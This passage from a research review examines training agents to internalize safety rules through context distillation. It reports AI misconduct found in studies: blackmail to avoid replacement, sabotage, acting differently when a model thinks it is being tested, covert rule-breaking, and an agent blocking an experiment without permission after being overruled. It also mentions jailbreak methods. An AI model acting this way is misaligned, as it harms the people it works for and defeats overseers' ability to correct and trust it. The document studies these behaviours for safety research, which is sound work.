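The student's scores on standard coding and arithmetic tests stayed within about two points of the original model's. To keep it from forgetting what it learned in earlier rounds, the researchers mixed full runs on other tasks into the later rounds. Without these runs, the third-round scores were 96.5% and 88.8%. But the researchers never trained the ToolQA agent on OfficeBench or vice versa, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would retain what it learned from one set of instructions after training on another.

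They also tested the method on types of ToolQA questions that weren't in the training data. The third-round student scored 86.4%, compared with 74.7% for Llama with all the hints and 87.1% for GPT-4o. That was well below the student's 97.9% on familiar questions.

### Learning to write out the prompt

A student that copies a teacher's outputs never sees the instructions behind them. Shin, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Prompt Internalization*, tried to fix this by also training the student to write the instructions out. For a request $x$, they collected the student's original answer $y^S$ and the teacher's answer $y^T$. The student then had to produce the prompt $p$ and a reason $r$ why the first answer should change into the second:

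$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PG}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PG}}=-\log P(p,r\mid y^S,y^T,x)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss on the teacher's answers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The training environment was simulated. A language model generated 1,000 requests, and Llama-3-8B served as both the agent and the computer or website that responded to it.

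On three agent tasks, the results were as follows:

| Task | Prompt length | With prompt | Trained on answers only | Trained on answers and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux commands | 474 tokens | 17.4% | 16.0% | 17.4% |
| Web browsing | 1,424 tokens | 17% | 12% | 14% |
| Web shopping | 1,285 tokens | 54.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |

The full method kept 100% of the prompted score on Linux tasks and 82% in both web browsing and shopping. The Linux result is weak evidence for the method, because the prompted model solved only 25 of 144 tasks and a model trained on answers alone solved 23. In web browsing, plain distillation that updated all of the model's weights scored 15%, slightly better than the full method. The gain in shopping is larger and suggests that writing out a long prompt can help.

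*Generative Context Distillation*, the paper's first version, tested a model trained only on the prompt and the reasons, without the loss on the teacher's answers. That model scored zero on all three tasks, so an agent's ability to recite a safety rule is poor evidence that it will follow the rule. The invented environments also limit the method's use for safety work, because a model that simulates its own server will practice only on the hazards it generates.

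### Experience from 749 software tasks

The instructions in these two experiments were fairly short. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) distilled an agent's much longer record of its own attempts at a task. They used 749 software-engineering tasks, each with a code repository and a problem to fix. The agent tried each task up to ten times, with its earlier attempts in context. For each task, the researchers kept one record in which the agent's fix passed after more than one attempt. These records averaged about 60 turns and 82,400 tokens.

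The teacher was the same model with a condensed version of the whole record in its prompt. For every turn in the record, it generated a new decision in light of the outcome. The student learned to predict those decisions from the history up to that turn. The method did not execute the new decisions, so it needed no further runs in the environment.

The base model solved 5.3% of the tasks without the experience and 76.4% with it in context. The distilled model solved 51.4%, keeping 64.8% of the gain. A model fine-tuned on the records themselves solved only 8.0%. One likely reason is that every record contains at least one failed attempt, so a model that imitates it learns the mistakes along with the fix. The distilled model kept more of the gain when trained on more teacher output, from 31.8% with one pass through each record to 64.8% with 16 passes.

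These scores come from the same 749 tasks that supplied the training experience. On 494 other tasks, training raised the success rate from 4.6% to 8.8%, a gain of about 4 points, compared with 46 on the training tasks. Much of what the student learned was evidently specific to particular tasks. The gain on the other tasks was nearly the same whether or not their repositories had appeared in training, which suggests that the student carried over general working habits rather than knowledge of the code.

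Unlike this kind of experience, a rulebook is the same text for every task, and its rules are meant to apply widely. A student might therefore carry more of it over to new tasks.

### What a task score can and cannot select

Most of this work also used a score to choose which runs to train on. Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills*, measured how much that selection contributes. They had GPT-4o write short hints based on an agent's failures and put three relevant hints in the prompt. They then kept the good runs and trained on them with the hints deleted. For comparison, they trained another copy on good runs made without hints.

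On household tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 79.9% of the time before training, 85.5% after training on its own good runs and 91.0% after training on the hinted ones. On shopping tasks, the two kinds of training gave almost the same score, 72.1 and 72.4 out of 100, up from 60.9. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the hints actually lowered the shopping score from 28.1 to 18.5, yet training on the best hinted runs raised it to 61.0. The score had picked out good runs from a teacher that was worse than the base model. (Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.)

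A task score doesn't select for caution in this way. In the disk cleanup example, deleting `old_dumps` frees the space whether or not another copy exists. Suppose a teacher follows a competence hint in 70% of its runs, and succeeds in 90% of those and 20% of the others. Among the successful runs, the share that follow the hint is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.9}{0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2}\approx 91\%.$$

Now suppose that the teacher checks for other copies in 70% of its runs. Because checking sometimes ends in a question that nobody answers, these runs succeed 85% of the time, and the unchecked ones 95%. The share of careful runs among the successes is

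$$\frac{0.7\times0.85}{0.7\times0.85+0.3\times0.95}\approx 68\%.$$

The same filter that increases the share of runs following a competence hint slightly reduces the share following a safety rule. If only one task in a hundred contained a real hazard, rejecting runs that caused damage wouldn't fix this, so the developer would have to select runs in which the agent performed the safety check.

The success rate is also a poor guide to which safety rules an agent needs. Following a rule that prevents a failure in one task out of 200 raises the success rate by at most half a point. That gain would be hard to detect, since the standard errors of the coached students' ToolQA averages were 0.3 to 0.7 points. A person who wrote hints only in response to failed runs might never write one for such a rule.

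### Rules with conditions

Safety rules also tend to come with conditions. For example, an agent may have to ask before deleting a database copy unless the user has already approved it, and approval for a different server doesn't count. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* measured how such nesting affects training. The researchers generated business policies with one, two or three layers of if-then rules and trained models on correct worked examples. The benchmark supplied the correct actions, rather than a prompted teacher model, so this isn't pure context distillation.

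Trained on 30,000 examples, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 98% of tasks with one layer, 59% with two and 52% with three. Trained on 1,000 examples, it succeeded on 4% or fewer regardless of the number of layers. The researchers then added a training stage on text about the policy, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and invented scenarios that applied the complicated rules. Combined with the 30,000 examples, this stage raised the success rates to 99%, 90% and 85%. The invented scenarios may be the most useful idea for a rulebook, since a developer can write many of them for a condition that rarely arises in ordinary work.

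Another test, on a set of customer-service tasks called τ-bench, comes closer to context distillation. Qwen3-32B solved 27.0% of the tasks with the policy in its prompt. After training on its own 282 successful runs, with the policy removed, it solved 23.5%. Adding the text about the policy raised this to 28.7%.

Agents had more trouble with exceptions to the policy. When a new instruction overrode part of it, Qwen3-32B succeeded 53% of the time with the original policy in its prompt. After training on 30,000 examples it never succeeded, though with the extra text its success rate was 25%. These rates don't show whether the failing agents were still following the old rule. If they were, a safety-trained agent could have the same trouble with legitimate exceptions and keep asking for permission the user had already given. The same tendency could be useful against a prompt that encourages recklessness.

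### Rules that matter in rare states

A rule can apply often even if it rarely makes a difference. An agent that lists files before deleting them does so in every cleanup, so the training data contains many examples even if the listing almost never prevents a loss. Context distillation copies the habit whether or not it prevents a loss. Reinforcement learning on task success would reinforce this habit only weakly, because most cleanups succeed without it. The competence results are therefore more encouraging for routine precautions than for other rules.

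Even so, one such habit proved hard to keep in the coaching experiment. The initial hints included an instruction to print values and look at them before answering. Of the habits in those hints, this is one of the closest to a safety check. Skipping it was a common mistake after the first round and still was after the second, despite corrective hints. The training may have failed to instill the habit, or the teacher may have skipped the step too.

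The student would get fewer chances to learn how to respond to an alarming discovery, because the training data shows that response only when a task contains something alarming. ToolQA had about 650 training questions, and the teacher attempted each one three times. If 1% of a similar set of cleanup tasks contained a hidden hazard, the student would see one in about 19 runs. That might be enough, since the second round of coaching drew on only 99 distinct situations and raised the ToolQA score by about 4 points. But the researchers found those situations by looking at wrong answers, and an agent that deletes files without checking doesn't produce a wrong answer when the deletion happens to cause no harm.

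On-policy training might not solve this. When Gou and colleagues tried it with reverse KL on two text games, the student kept 9.1% and 0.4% of the benefit of experience, compared with 96.7% and 98.4% under their usual method. They suspect that the student rarely made good decisions on its own, so the teacher had none to reinforce. The same problem would arise with an agent that never asks whether a backup is the only copy. But the teacher could still give the delete command a low probability, so on-policy training may be better at discouraging a dangerous action than at teaching the right alternative.

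Their usual method suggests another way to cover rare hazards. A developer could show the teacher the full record of a past accident and ask what it would do at the step before the damage. This is safe even for the worst accidents because nobody has to execute the answer. The difficulty is that the teacher has hindsight. If it knows that `old_dumps` held the only copies, it may leave the directory alone, when an agent without that knowledge ought to check whether other copies exist. The student could then learn to avoid directories that look like `old_dumps` without learning to check for other copies.

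## Anthropic's experiments with instructions removed before training

Anthropic has used context distillation to change how an agent behaves in situations that could lead it to do harm. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) added a paragraph about good character to a model's prompt, recorded its responses to ethical dilemmas, and trained the model on those responses with the paragraph removed. The method closely follows the two-stage recipe, but the paragraph was less like a safety rulebook, since it had fewer than 80 words and described an attitude rather than procedures. The dilemmas involved blackmail and sabotage, and none of them tested whether an agent would delete something it shouldn't.

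### The dilemmas

The blackmail test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. The model plays Alex, an agent that manages a fictional company's email, with instructions in its system prompt to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and will replace it that afternoon with a system that has different goals. To close off the honest alternatives, the experimenters wrote a scenario in which colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind and the chief executive is out of reach. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. No model resorted to blackmail in control runs without the threat or the conflicting goals.

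Kutasov and colleagues averaged the results of three tests of this kind. In the other two, the agent can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs. The researchers mainly blame gaps in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools.

The models in the 2025 study often wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. An agent that erases the only copy of a database, by contrast, has usually overlooked the danger, and training that gives ethical principles more weight might not help with that.

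### Training on good conduct, with and without an instruction

The researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They sampled the model's responses and used a language model to discard those in which the assistant acted unethically. Training on the remaining 10,000 or so transcripts lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the model that scored responses in Anthropic's ordinary training was even less effective.

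They then repeated the procedure, adding an instruction to the system prompt during sampling and removing it before training. They still discarded the responses that took the bait. With the best instruction, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. The table also includes a dataset of advice, described below.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misalignment rate |
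|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas, no added instruction | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas, best added instruction | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Dilemmas, added instruction, larger set | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | Not stated | 19% |

The best instruction tells the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and work openly within established rules. It also describes the model as "deeply opposed to deception" and tells it to object loudly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. Six shorter instructions each cover one of these themes: deference to humans, transparency, respect for norms, honesty, uncertainty and the handling of injustice. None of them mentions blackmail or sabotage.

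Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, describes this step as rewriting the responses to include deliberation about values. The longer account is the better guide to the method because it lists the instructions and explains how the researchers added and removed them.

The researchers also tried the reverse. An instruction to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals makes the model behave worse, so they left it out of sampling and placed it in front of well-behaved responses during training. They report that this lowered the misalignment rate by more. The student sees an instruction that the responses don't follow, and learns to behave well in spite of it. (Training under a different prompt from the one used in sampling is known as recontextualization.)

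### How the responses differed

Kutasov and colleagues quote two training responses in which the assistant refuses to cheat. In the response sampled with the best instruction, the assistant could alter performance data to improve its standing in an unfair comparison. It notes that this would be falsification and that a compliance email forbids it, then plans to finish its urgent work, document the situation and raise the unfair criteria through proper channels.

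In the response sampled without an instruction, an AI that inspects fishing vessels has a chance to sabotage a rival system. The AI discusses a damaged propeller, the rival's poor safety record and its own goals at length. It rejects sabotage in one sentence, saying that sabotage would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks.

The first response also contains the line "I am explicitly opposed to deception", which is probably a trace of the deleted instruction. Liu and colleagues' student models similarly tended to cite guides they couldn't see. Those citations refer to a document that the operator can't find, whereas a trace of a character instruction describes the model itself, and training may then make that description true. A developer could therefore make the traces less misleading by phrasing some rules as descriptions of the agent ("you list files before deleting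 them"), although the experiment didn't compare the two phrasings.

### Why filtering alone may have done so little

It seems odd that 10,000 examples of correct behavior in near-copies of the test should help so little. A short calculation, which Kutasov and colleagues do not make, suggests one reason. Let $A$ be the set of responses that avoid the bait, and suppose that the model already produces one 78% of the time in the training scenarios, as it does in the tests. Filtering leaves the relative frequencies of the good responses unchanged and only removes the bad ones, so the forward KL from the filtered responses to the untrained model is

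$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,A)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\ln\frac{1}{p(A\mid x)}=\ln\frac{1}{0.78}\approx 0.25\text{ nats}$$

for an entire response. By comparison, the single decision about the hard reset in the earlier example had a gap of 0.96 nats. Nearly everything in the filtered transcripts is text that the model would have written anyway, so training has little to correct.

An instruction widens this gap because it makes the teacher write things that the student would rarely write, such as a list of its ethical obligations. The reversed instruction also widens the gap, by changing what the student would write. If telling the model to stop at nothing raised its misalignment rate to 60%, well-behaved responses would be at least $\ln(1/0.4)\approx 0.92$ nats away from what it would write under that instruction.

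A wide gap isn't enough to make data useful, since responses in French would also differ from what the model would have written. The calculation explains why the plain filtered data taught little, but it doesn't show which part of the instructed responses was responsible for their effect.

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, suggest another reason. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been fine-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning, and traced its blackmail in the same scenario largely to the teacher model that wrote the fine-tuning responses. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with a different teacher's removed the blackmail, but dropping the prompts from the data did not. If the same is true of Claude, responses sampled without an instruction could pass on the model's bad tendencies even after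 filtering. The instruction would then have helped by making the model a better teacher. Both explanations could be correct.

### Whether the written reasons made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from examples that display admirable reasoning than from correct actions alone. Similarity to the test can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%, because both datasets used the same kind of scenario. The number of transcripts can't explain it either, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset. The total amount of text wasn't decisive, because the advice dataset was a tenth the size of the smaller dilemma datasets yet worked better than the plain one.

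Response length is harder to dismiss, because responses that deliberate are probably longer and the researchers do not report a comparison at equal length.

The actions may also have differed in other ways, because the filter checked only that the assistant had resisted the temptation to misbehave. In the quoted examples, one agent also documents the problem and reports it to the people responsible, while the other only declines to sabotage its rival. A student trained on responses like the first may have learned a better alternative to cheating, as well as better reasons not to cheat.

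A further experiment could separate these possibilities by training three students. The first would train on the instructed responses unchanged, the second on the same responses with the ethical deliberation removed, and the third on the same responses with the deliberation replaced by equally long remarks about practical details. If the first student did much better than the third, the reasons themselves would be responsible.

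The deliberation in the responses could plausibly produce the good conduct. All of these datasets had extended thinking turned off, so the deliberation is part of the visible response. If the model writes it before acting, it is in the context when the model chooses its action, and it works much like a short safety prompt. The student would then have learned to write itself this reminder and would behave well because of it.

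If so, the good conduct may depend on the model having room to deliberate. The 2025 tests prompted the model to deliberate about its next steps, but an operator of a coding agent may ask for commands without commentary. A developer who trains a rulebook into an agent this way should therefore also test it with explanations switched off.

### What can be said about retention

Kutasov and colleagues do not report how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved with the instruction in its prompt, so retention cannot be computed. Their results do set a lower limit. If the prompted model misbehaved in $r$ percent of runs, retention for the smaller dataset would be

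$$\text{retention}=\frac{22-3}{22-r}.$$

Since $r$ can't be less than zero, retention is at least $19/22\approx 0.86$ if the instruction helps at all. For the larger dataset, the minimum is $21/22\approx 0.95$. If the prompted model misbehaved in 10% of runs, retention for the smaller dataset would be about 1.58, and the student would misbehave much less often than its teacher.

Filtering accounts for part of the improvement behind these high values, since filtered data lowered the rate to 15% without any instruction. The tests also closely resembled the training scenarios, so the limits apply to familiar hazards and may not hold for held-out ones.

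The closest published figures for a prompted model come from the 2025 study, where Anthropic added three plain rules to Claude Opus 4's prompt, including one against using personal affairs as leverage. Blackmail fell from 96% to 37%, and the leaking of confidential documents fell from 96% to 75%. These figures can't be used as the value of $r$ because the model and the instruction were both different, but they show that a model may often break a clear rule in its own prompt. An exact copy of that prompted model would still blackmail in more than a third of runs, which is a strong reason to filter the teacher's responses.

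### Advice instead of dilemmas

Training a model on near-copies of a test makes the test less informative, because the model may learn little more than how to behave in that kind of scenario. It may even learn to recognize the test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was being evaluated. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it said were real and 6.5% of those it said were evaluations.

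Kutasov and colleagues built a dataset in which the user faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. Training on three million tokens of this data matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that the model itself faced.

One conversation that the researchers picked at random raises issues similar to those in a safety rulebook. A security architect for a power grid explains that staff must authorize any automated defense that could affect more than 10% of network capacity. Attackers are exploiting the delay this causes, and the architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number. It asks why an automated response in 2019 cut off power to 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only measures that have little impact and are easy to reverse.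 A human would still have to approve anything that could seriously disrupt service.

The rulebook in the disk cleanup example makes the same distinction between reversible and irreversible steps. A developer could write similar conversations about server work, in which a user asks whether it is safe to delete `old_dumps` and the model explains what to check and why. The grid example is a reason to try this, but none of the tests measured whether training on such conversations makes an agent more careful with commands.

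The advice data also came from a prompted teacher. Claude first received a summary of the unwanted behavior and derived relevant principles from its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. It turned these into scenarios and user messages, then made the messages more realistic. It answered each message with part of the constitution in its system prompt. Finally, a new instance of Claude read the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow it more closely. The student was trained on the resulting conversations without the summary, principles or constitution text.

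Leaving out the revision of the user messages raised the misalignment rate to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewrite raised it to 19%, barely better than the original 22%. The answers without the rewrite still came from a model with part of the constitution in its prompt, so training on them was the simplest form of context distillation. The rewrite is also context distillation, because the model that performs it is given text that the student is not, but that model starts from a draft and can compare it with the relevant section.

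This ablation is weaker evidence for the value of reasons than the comparison of dilemma datasets, because a rewrite can correct bad advice, add reasons and improve the writing all at once. It hardly matters to a developer which of these helped. In practice, one pass with the rules in the prompt may not be enough, and a second pass against the specific rule may be worthwhile.

The second pass is harder to apply to an agent's trajectory. The teacher can freely rewrite the explanation before a command, but if it changes the command, the recorded output no longer matches. The developer then has to restore the sandbox to that point and rerun the rest of the task.

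### Documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach models the constitution by training them on documents that Claude wrote, and then on ordinary chats. The documents included blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers discussing the constitution, as well as stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

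Training on these documents differs from context distillation, which uses a prompted model's responses to tasks. Askell and colleagues warned that training on a prompt's own text teaches a model to expect such text rather than to act on it. These documents mostly discussed the constitution or portrayed behavior that fits it, which may be why they changed behavior as well as knowledge. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less.

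Such documents could cover rules that seldom apply, as the invented scenarios used to teach business policies do. The agent would still need practice carrying out those rules with real commands.

The gains from this training also persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller model, some of which had been trained on the documents and on high-quality chats. The versions that behaved better beforehand still behaved better afterward. But this later training rewarded harmlessness, whereas much of an agent's training rewards finishing tasks, sometimes even when the agent takes a shortcut. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that encourage cheating.

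### Behavior far from the training data

To see whether the improvements carried over to other situations, the researchers used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers more kinds of misbehavior than the three dilemmas. Of the models they compared, the one trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behavior. Training on dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on this assessment, although it had nearly eliminated misalignment on the three-dilemma tests.

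Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very different from the dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only supporting evidence.

According to Anthropic, every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to the May 2026 report had a perfect score on the original blackmail test, but some of these models still fail in other scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new scenarios that would make current models fail. In one, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and been overruled. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs,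 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 2 of 20. The five Claude models tested always told the team what they had done. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use because the researchers were looking for scenarios that cause failures.

This kind of failure matters for an operations agent because the agent's motive is good. An agent that stops someone else's job to prevent what it sees as harm has still acted outside its authority and may cause damage. A rulebook would require it to raise the concern and wait. An agent trained to reason better about ethics therefore still needs training to stay within the task.

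In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, when the effects of training on the advice data carried over to the broader assessment and the effects of training on the dilemma data did not. But it is a reason to treat the advice result as encouraging rather than typical.

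Kutasov and colleagues found that an AI's name can be one such narrow context. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. They think that under other names the model relied less on its safety training and more on text about AIs in its training data, including science fiction. Companies often give their agents product names, so a developer should vary the agent's name in the training runs and test the distilled model under names not used in training.

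## Safety specifications learned through written reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues got better results from training on responses that showed good reasons, but those reasons were part of the visible reply. OpenAI's reasoning models first write out their reasoning in a chain of thought that users mostly don't see. OpenAI uses a method called deliberative alignment to train these models to recall its safety rules in the chain of thought and apply them. This is context distillation in which the student copies the teacher's reasoning about the rules along with its answers.

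An agent that can reason from its rules might also handle dangers the rules don't mention. The published tests measured refusals and deception, not destructive commands, so we can only infer how the results apply to an agent that runs servers.

### How a model learns rules it no longer sees

OpenAI introduced the method with its o1 model, in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). The company starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each request, it puts the safety rules for that category of request in the system prompt and samples a chain of thought and an answer. A judge model that is also given the rules scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to more requests and training makes the responses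 that the judge scores highly more likely.

Earlier methods, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, used written principles to revise and grade answers, but left the principles themselves out of the text that the student learned to write. In deliberative alignment, the content of the rules is in the text that the student learns to write. If $z$ is the chain of thought, the forward KL from teacher to student splits in two:

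$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid c,x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(\cdot\mid c,x)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid c,x,z)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the gap between the student's and the teacher's reasoning, and the second is the gap between their answers given the same reasoning. If the reasoning quotes the rule that applies, both the student and the teacher have that rule in context, so the second term may be small even before training. Training then mainly has to reduce the first term, which falls as the student learns to write out the right rule for each request. Because each quotation follows a request it applies to, the student learns when the rule is relevant as well as what it says.

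The teacher's rules differ between categories, so a student that couldn't tell which rules applied would learn an average of them. Reasoning lets the student work out the category before it answers. In OpenAI's published example, a user encodes a request with a letter-substitution cipher. The model decodes it, finds that the user wants help hiding from the police, recalls the policy on facilitating wrongdoing and refuses. Agents are often in a similar position, such as when an agent may not know whether a directory is safe to delete until it looks inside.

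### What each training stage contributes

*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) tested the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning stages separately for a related method, in which a model that reads images and text learns to reflect on its responses in light of a safety policy. The tests used three jailbreaks, which are ways of disguising a harmful request so that a model complies. The untrained model responded safely 43.9% of the time on average. Fine-tuning alone raised this to 90.2%, and reinforcement learning alone raised it to 81.6%. On one jailbreak, reinforcement learning alone reached only 59.5%, compared with 90.5% for fine-tuning alone and 97.0% for both together.

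One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model sometimes produces. If a model mentions the relevant rule in 1% of its attempts and training samples eight attempts per task, 92% of tasks yield no example to reward. Fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning makes attempts that mention the rule common.

OpenAI reports that the method generalizes well to safety scenarios unlike those in training. It also found that o1 was better than its earlier model GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests that look suspicious. But GPT-4o doesn't write a chain of thought before it answers, so that comparison can't separate the effect of the safety training from the effect of reasoning. Generalizing to other languages may require training data in those languages. In a small experiment, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the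 Prompt”* (Al Sahili, 2026) found that translating the chains of thought used in safety training worked better than training in English only, often even on English tests.

### The same kind of rules in the prompt and in the weights

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, reproduced the fine-tuning stage on open models and also tested those models with safety rules in the prompt, which allows a rough estimate of retention. They sampled reasoning and answers to harmful requests with detailed rules in the prompt, filtered them using GPT-4o, and fine-tuned on 500 examples without the rules. The table shows the harmfulness of responses, from 0 to 100, for plain requests and for two jailbreaks, PAP and PAIR.

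| Model | Requests | Base model | Rules in prompt | Trained on reasoning about rules | Trained on plain refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepthought-8B | Plain | 7.02 | 1.20 | 2.12 | 0.00 |
| Deepthought-8B | PAP | 40.30 | 19.44 | 28.93 | 4.95 |
| Deepthought-8B | PAIR | 69.31 | 41.19 | 67.53 | 43.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 0.64 | 2.28 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | PAP | 16.49 | 51.24 | 13.58 | 7.98 |
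| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 38.41 | 63.78 | 33.91 | 32.02 |

For Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, retention was 0.84 on plain requests, 0.55 under PAP and 0.06 under PAIR. Perhaps the trained model didn't recall the rules when requests were disguised, because its training requests were not. A model with the rules in its prompt doesn't have to recall them. These retention estimates are rough because the prompted model had the rules for every category in its prompt, while the training data was generated with the rules for one category at a time. Jin and colleagues also left reinforcement learning out of this experiment.

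Llama-3-8B isn't a reasoning model, and putting rules in its prompt made it much worse under attack. Training on the filtered responses still made it slightly safer than the base model under both jailbreaks, so filtering can evidently make up for a poor teacher.

Training on plain refusals gave the lowest harm scores in every set of results, but it made the models refuse many harmless requests. Training on reasoning about brief principles with worked cases beat training on reasoning about long rules in all six comparisons, and it left the models more helpful. Jin and colleagues think that long rules focus a model on the dangers they list and lead it to neglect others.

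Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found another weakness when they trained six student models on reasoning from seven teachers. The students learned to reason like their teachers but kept some unsafe behavior from their base models, even after reinforcement learning. A more capable teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student. Many failures were inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, the students responded safely more than half the time to a significant fraction of the requests they had first answered unsafely.

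The unsafe responses also tended to be closer to what the base model would have written. To find the safest of eight responses, Pathmanathan and Huang therefore chose the one whose internal representation was least like the base model's. Successful attacks fell by 28–35% on average across three benchmarks, while scores on two general tests fell by about 8% and 11%. An agent could similarly draft several plans when a task might call for a destructive command, as long as it chose among them before executing any.

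### Training agents against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, applied deliberative alignment to agents. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on a specification against covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Under the specification, the model must also treat doubtful cases as violations, and refuse and escalate when it can't comply.

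In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, one of the researchers explained the training. In the main training tasks, the agent could finish only by secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to refuse and report the conflict. Other, nearly identical tasks had an honest solution, so an agent couldn't succeed by refusing everything. The researchers recorded runs with the specification in the prompt, kept those with both good reasoning and good actions, and fine-tuned the models on them without the specification in the prompt. During reinforcement learning, they scored only the actions, because scoring the reasoning could teach a model to write whatever the grader scores highly.

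The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. These were built separately from the training tasks and covered a much wider range of misbehavior, such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers read the chains of thought and counted only unambiguous cases, so a looser count might double these rates.

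OpenAI's announcement does not include the rate for the original models with the specification in their prompts, so the results set only a lower limit on retention, as with Anthropic's dilemmas. If the prompt helps at all, that limit is about 0.97 for both models. It applies to hazards that were largely held out, unlike Anthropic's limit, which applied to familiar ones.

This is far better than Deepthought-8B's retention under attack. OpenAI's models were more capable and went through reinforcement learning. Their specification was also at most about a page long, while Jin and colleagues' rules covered twelve categories of harm. A long operations rulebook is more like Jin and colleagues' rules, so a developer shouldn't count on retention of 0.97.

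Deception also fell less in conversations meant to represent ordinary use, from 31.4% to 14.2%, a reduction of 55% instead of 97%. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two reductions differently and does not fully understand why this one was smaller.

In another experiment, the researchers trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, then gave it the anti-scheming training. It then attempted sabotage less often, and tended to do it openly when it did. In some runs it announced the sabotage in advance and emailed people about it afterward. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database and reports the deletion hasn't acted covertly either, so the rules for an operations agent have to forbid the damage as well as the concealment.

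### When recall goes wrong

The few covert actions that remained after training show several ways recall can fail. Sometimes the model never mentioned the specification, and sometimes it cited the rule against deception but deceived anyway. Very rarely, it invented a principle, claiming that the first rule required it to lie.

But a model may not have to recall the specification explicitly to behave well. According to the talk, a trained model cited the specification in 81.5% of runs and acted covertly in 0.3%. Even if all the covert actions came from the 18.5% of runs without a citation, only about 1.6% of those runs would be covert, well below the rate of nearly 9% before training. Either the training also changed behavior directly, or the model skipped the citation mostly in runs where it was unlikely to deceive anyway.

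The researchers then trained the model further with reinforcement learning on coding, using more than 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training. Citations fell to 65.8% and covert actions rose to 0.8%. In several runs, the model wrote that secrecy was bad but that finishing the task mattered more. Most of the effect survived, but a developer who trains an agent further should retest its caution afterward.

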